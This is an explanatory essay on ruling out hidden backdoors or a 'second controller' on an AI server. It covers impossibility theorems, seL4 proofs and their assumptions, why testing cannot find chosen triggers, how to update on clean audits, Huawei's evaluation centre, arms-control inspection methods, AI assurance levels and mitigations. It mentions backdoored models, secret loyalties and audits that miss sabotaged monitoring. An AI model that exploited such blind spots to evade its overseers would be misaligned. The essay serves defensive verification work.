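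No algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever accept the password "codenih". If one could, someone could take any program P and write a new one that runs P first and accepts the password only after P has finished. Checking the new program would then reveal whether P ever stops, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible. Harrison and colleagues later used the same strategy for access rights.

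Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, reached a similar result by a shorter route. Cohen defined a virus as a program that changes other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose a program runs a supposedly perfect virus detector on itself, then does nothing if the detector labels it a virus and infects other files if it doesn't. The detector is wrong either way, so it can't be perfect.

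Watching what programs do doesn't avoid the problem. Cohen pointed out that a compiler fits the definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, even though it is working as intended.

These results rule out a single procedure that always finishes and is right about every program, but they don't make detection hopeless (Evans, 2017, *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*). They allow a tool that sometimes stops without an answer, or one that rejects every program it can't prove safe and so also rejects some harmless ones. Rice noted that special methods would exist for particular cases. Cohen likewise wrote that for any particular virus there is a scheme that detects it, but that any such scheme can be evaded by another virus.

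The theorems strictly apply only to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so an examiner could in principle step through them all. But the number of possible states for even one kilobyte of memory is 2,467 digits long, so no one could ever check them all.

Even a perfect check of a system's behaviour could not distinguish a backdoor from a documented feature, because the difference depends on what the maker intended and what the customer knew.

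### A proof about one kernel

The operating system's kernel is a good place to attempt a proof, because whoever controls it controls the programs that run on it. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, whereas mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. It stays small by leaving file systems, device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*).

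According to the seL4 project, the main proof shows that the kernel's C code behaves as a formal specification describes "and nothing more". If somebody added an undocumented command that granted full rights, the proof would fail because the specification does not include that behavior. On some processors, another proof shows that the compiled program matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that the kernel can stop one program from changing another's data, taking its resources or learning its secrets without permission. The seL4 project completed the proof about secrets for 64-bit Arm processors in 2026.

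This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because people constructed the proof for one particular program. The first version of the proof took 11 person-years and about 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C. A computer then checked every step, which is much easier than finding them.

Heiser says the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size. An operating system with a specification a thousand times larger would need about a million times as much work, unless its designers could split it into parts and verify each one separately.

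Since the proof's completion in 2009, nobody has found a case where the verified code departs from its specification, while people have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. At DEF CON in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers to take over a drone protected by seL4, and none succeeded.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

The seL4 project publishes its assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. The table's right-hand column adds the reason each one matters to someone looking for a second controller.

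| Assumption | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it | A trigger in the chip could give a program full rights |
| No device with direct access to memory misbehaves | Such a device could overwrite the kernel |
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on Arm) | This code handles entry to the kernel and exit from it |
| The start-up code is correct (about 1,200 lines) | The proof begins only after this code has finished |
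| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | A mistake could make the kernel crash or use the wrong data |
| People have identified every condition needed for the kernel's own use of memory | The proof checker can't confirm that the list is complete |
| The hardware model includes every way that information can leak | It leaves out leaks through timing, so the proof about secrets doesn't cover them |
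| The underlying logic is consistent, and the proof checker works | An error here could invalidate everything, but the project considers it very unlikely |

The release notes for seL4 version 16.0.0 describe a flaw that could crash the kernel on some older Arm processors, even in verified versions. The flaw violated the proof's cache assumption, so the proof itself was still valid.

Installing seL4 would not be enough for the company to rule out a second controller on its AI server. The current proofs apply only when the kernel uses one processor core, and a server has many. Somebody also has to configure the system correctly, because the kernel will enforce permissions even if they are wrong. A login program with a secret second password would still accept that password when running on seL4.

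### Proofs written by AI agents

Researchers can now prove several of these assumptions. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small operating system used for teaching at MIT. Their proof starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel and covers start-up code, assembly code, caches, direct memory access by devices, and eight processor cores running at once.

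The main theorem covers what appears on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem also covers power cuts and several other commands. It doesn't guarantee that the system will respond, or that one program can't leak data to another.

AI agents wrote about 1.6 million lines of proofs for 6,657 lines of kernel code. The project took 102 days. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the approach in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. A separate program checked the proofs, so they did not have to trust the agents. People only had to read the final theorem and decide whether it stated the property they wanted.

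The project found 11 bugs in xv6 and another in the official RISC-V processor model that the proof relied on. Correcting the model makes the proof more trustworthy, but an actual chip may still differ from the model.

If agents continue to make proofs easier to produce, operators may get them for much larger programs. Operators will still need a precise statement of what the program should do. Nobody has such a statement for a language model that must never favour an outsider. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some model backdoors are undetectable in practice. A proof about the software that confines the model is a more realistic aim.

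### Why testing cannot try every trigger

Without a proof or readable code, an examiner has to try inputs and see what happens. Suppose a backdoor opens for just one 128-bit value, about as long as 16 typed characters. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) such values. At a trillion tries a second, testing them all would take about 10¹⁹ years, hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe. A million machines sharing the work would need about ten trillion years.

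Search time rises steeply with the length of the trigger. At the same speed, an examiner could try every 32-bit value in under a hundredth of a second, but would need about seven months to try every 64-bit value. An attacker can therefore defeat the search by adding a few characters. The search would be even slower on a language model, which takes far longer than a trillionth of a second to answer.

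Testing supports a weaker claim. If a million randomly chosen inputs all produce correct behaviour, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a million such inputs cause a problem. This is useful evidence about accidental faults, which often affect many inputs, but almost no evidence about a trigger that somebody chose because no one else would type it.

### How much a clean result should change an estimate

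Operators can still estimate how much a check has reduced the chance of hidden access. If 100 of 10,000 similar servers have hidden access, the chance for any one server is 1 per cent. A check that catches 46 per cent of cases and never raises a false alarm would find 46 of the 100 and give the other 9,954 servers a clean result. Of those, 54 would have hidden access, so the chance for a server with a clean result is about 0.54 per cent.

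In general, if *p* is the chance before the check and *m* is the chance that the check misses a real case:

**chance after a clean result = pm ÷ (pm + 1 − p)**

If three independent checks each caught 46 per cent of the cases that reached them, about 16 of the 100 cases would remain undiscovered. A server that passed all three would have about a 0.16 per cent chance of having a second controller.

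Now suppose that no check can detect 25 of the 100 cases, perhaps because they involve a chip or a stolen key and every check examines only software. Those 25 will remain however many checks the operator runs, so the chance that a second controller exists can't fall below about 0.25 per cent.

| Clean results | Every case is equally easy to find | A quarter of cases are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
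| One | 0.54% | 0.54% |
| Three | 0.16% | 0.30% |
| Ten | 0.002% | 0.25% |

All these inputs are illustrative. One AI model scored 46 per cent in the BinaryAudit test, but the researchers had made little effort to disguise the backdoors. The chance that a server has hidden access despite a clean result depends heavily on the share of real servers that have it, which nobody knows. If that share were 10 per cent, the chance after one clean result would be about 5.7 per cent.

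Independent checks are also hard to achieve. Running the same scanner three times adds almost nothing, and three AI models trained on similar text may overlook the same backdoor. After two or three software scans, an operator will probably learn less from another scan than from a different kind of check, such as reading the firmware from its memory chip with a separate device.

### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

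Britain spent more than a decade checking Huawei equipment for its telephone and internet networks. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 to do this work. Huawei owned the centre, but its permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. An oversight board monitored the centre's work from 2014. In later years, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

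In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board was content that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced any risks to national security. Two years later, in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, the board offered "only limited assurance" on the same question. It repeated that phrase in 2019, as Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post, and in 2020, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

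The board's main complaint was poor engineering. Li and Soo write that the board ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects it had found. That is some reassurance about those defects, but it doesn't show that the equipment had no backdoors. Badly written code makes a deliberate flaw harder to recognise and gives intruders plenty of accidental flaws to use.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* shows how slow the work was. In 2020 the centre's 39 staff produced 30 reports, 24 of them on individual products. The NCSC also wanted to be able to link the source code Huawei gave the centre to the software in British networks. Ten years after the centre opened, Huawei made this possible for eight product builds in one year and promised to do the same for all its official releases for British network operators.

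The same report calls the centre's experts world-class and says that Huawei fixed the vulnerabilities they reported, but it found no overall improvement in Huawei's engineering and security quality during 2020. Finding and fixing individual flaws had not changed the engineering practices that led to them.

The job became harder in May 2020, when the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei. The NCSC feared that it could no longer provide enough assurance about some products and advised network operators to stop buying them. The British government also decided to remove Huawei equipment from the country's 5G networks by 2027.

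The centre depended on Huawei to supply what it examined. In 2020 Huawei was late in meeting six of the centre's nine hardware requests, though the board found that this did not affect the work. The board also insisted that the NCSC must be free to choose which products the centre analysed, after a contractual matter had limited that choice in practice. A supplier that can influence the choice can keep its worst product from being examined.

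### Equipment that neither side trusts

Arms-control researchers have had to design for two parties that each expect the other to cheat. Suppose one country has agreed to dismantle a nuclear warhead, and inspectors from another want to confirm that the warhead is real. They could check with a radiation detector, but its full readings would reveal secrets about the warhead's design. Researchers have therefore built detectors with an "information barrier", which keeps the readings inside the device and shows only a green or red light.

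The host country worries that the device secretly records the readings, while the inspectors worry that the host has added a trigger that turns the light green for a fake warhead. Britain and Norway began joint research on such problems in 2007 and designed an information barrier together.

Joint inspection is one part of the solution. The host and the inspectors agree on a simple design, examine the parts, watch the assembly, and then each put their own seals on the finished device. The host must be sure that no secrets can get out, and the inspectors must be sure that the device's light shows the true result.

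Random selection makes cheating riskier. Suppose the host supplies ten identical-looking devices, two of them rigged. The inspectors choose one at random to use on the warhead and three others to take home and dismantle. They can't take home the one they used, because it may contain secrets. The chance that they use a rigged device is 20 per cent. If they do, the chance that the three they dismantle are all unrigged is about 67 per cent, so the host cheats undetected about 13 per cent of the time. Rigging any other number of devices would not improve the host's chance.

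This check works only if taking a rigged device apart reveals the change. If both countries bought the same chip from a company that had put a backdoor in it, all ten devices would match despite being compromised.

The company with the AI server could use the same method by ordering several identical servers, choosing at random which to use, and sending another to a laboratory. Someone who had tampered with only one server would not know whether the company would use it or send it to the laboratory.

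Baker and colleagues include jointly inspected monitoring devices in a larger scheme for verifying agreements about AI. The scheme has six largely independent layers: security features in AI chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Ideally, each layer could verify an agreement by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. The first three are not yet secure enough for this.

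Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. They could also repeat part of the work that a country says its chips have done, but this needs a data centre that both sides trust, which raises the original problem again.

### Assurance levels for AI companies

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditors have to take on trust.

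| Level | Length and access | What the auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; questions to the model, and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; some access to internals, many documents, and staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion, and hardware compromised before delivery | Several million dollars a year |
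| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, and tests that destroy sample hardware | Completely new ways of cheating, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for leading AI systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

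A customer checking for hidden access needs to know which level an audit reached. At AAL-1, the auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them, so a clean report is weak evidence against a secret loyalty in the model. AAL-2 auditors check that the model they examined is the one in use. Only AAL-4 includes a search for hardware tampering, and Brundage and colleagues say that even then no verification system offers an absolute guarantee.

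### Acting on the remaining doubt

An operator can sometimes remove a hidden controller without finding it. For example, a company could take its AI server offline and rebuild it from known sources, starting with the firmware, because malicious firmware can survive an operating system reinstall. It would then install programs that independent parties have reproduced from source code, and model weights whose hash matches the supplier's.

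Restoring everything from a backup would be riskier than rebuilding. Cohen pointed out that if a virus waits long enough before doing damage, the backups will contain it too. A rebuild removes anything an intruder added to the server's software, but it reinstalls any backdoor that was already in the official source code or weights, and it doesn't remove one in the chips.

The company should replace every key and password in its inventory after the rebuild. If it replaces them earlier, an intruder who still controls the server can copy the new ones. The company should create the new keys on a separate clean machine and make every system reject the old ones. This locks out anyone whose only means of control was a stolen key.

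Using independent suppliers can help or hurt, depending on how their products are arranged. Suppose a company buys firewalls from two suppliers, and each firewall has a 1 per cent chance of containing a backdoor. If the company puts one behind the other, an intruder has to get through both, and the chance that both have backdoors is one in 10,000. If each firewall guards a separate entrance to the same network, either backdoor is enough, and the chance of at least one is nearly 2 per cent. The first figure is correct only if the two products have no relevant parts in common. Two brands that use the same software library may have the same backdoor.

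Limiting what each component can do helps even if every check has missed a backdoor. Heiser describes a payment terminal based on seL4 that reuses a graphics driver from Linux, a much larger system that nobody has fully verified. The driver runs in its own virtual machine and can communicate only through channels the designer set up, so a backdoor in it could corrupt the display but not take over the terminal.

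The company could treat its AI model the same way. A small, separate program would give the model one support ticket and that customer's record, then pass on the model's answer. The model could still leak that record or give bad advice, but it couldn't reach other customers' records or the administrators' controls unless the separate program also had a flaw.

Every clean result should expire. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and security settings, and lapse when any of them changes significantly. They would review slow-changing matters like management once or twice a year, examine new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitor settings continuously.

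Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one clean check has reduced the chance of hidden access from 1 per cent to 0.54 per cent. Suppose also that each monthly update adds a 0.1 per cent chance of bringing in a new backdoor, a figure that is also invented. After five updates the chance would be back above 1 per cent, so the company should check again before then, and sooner if it changes suppliers or an administrator leaves.
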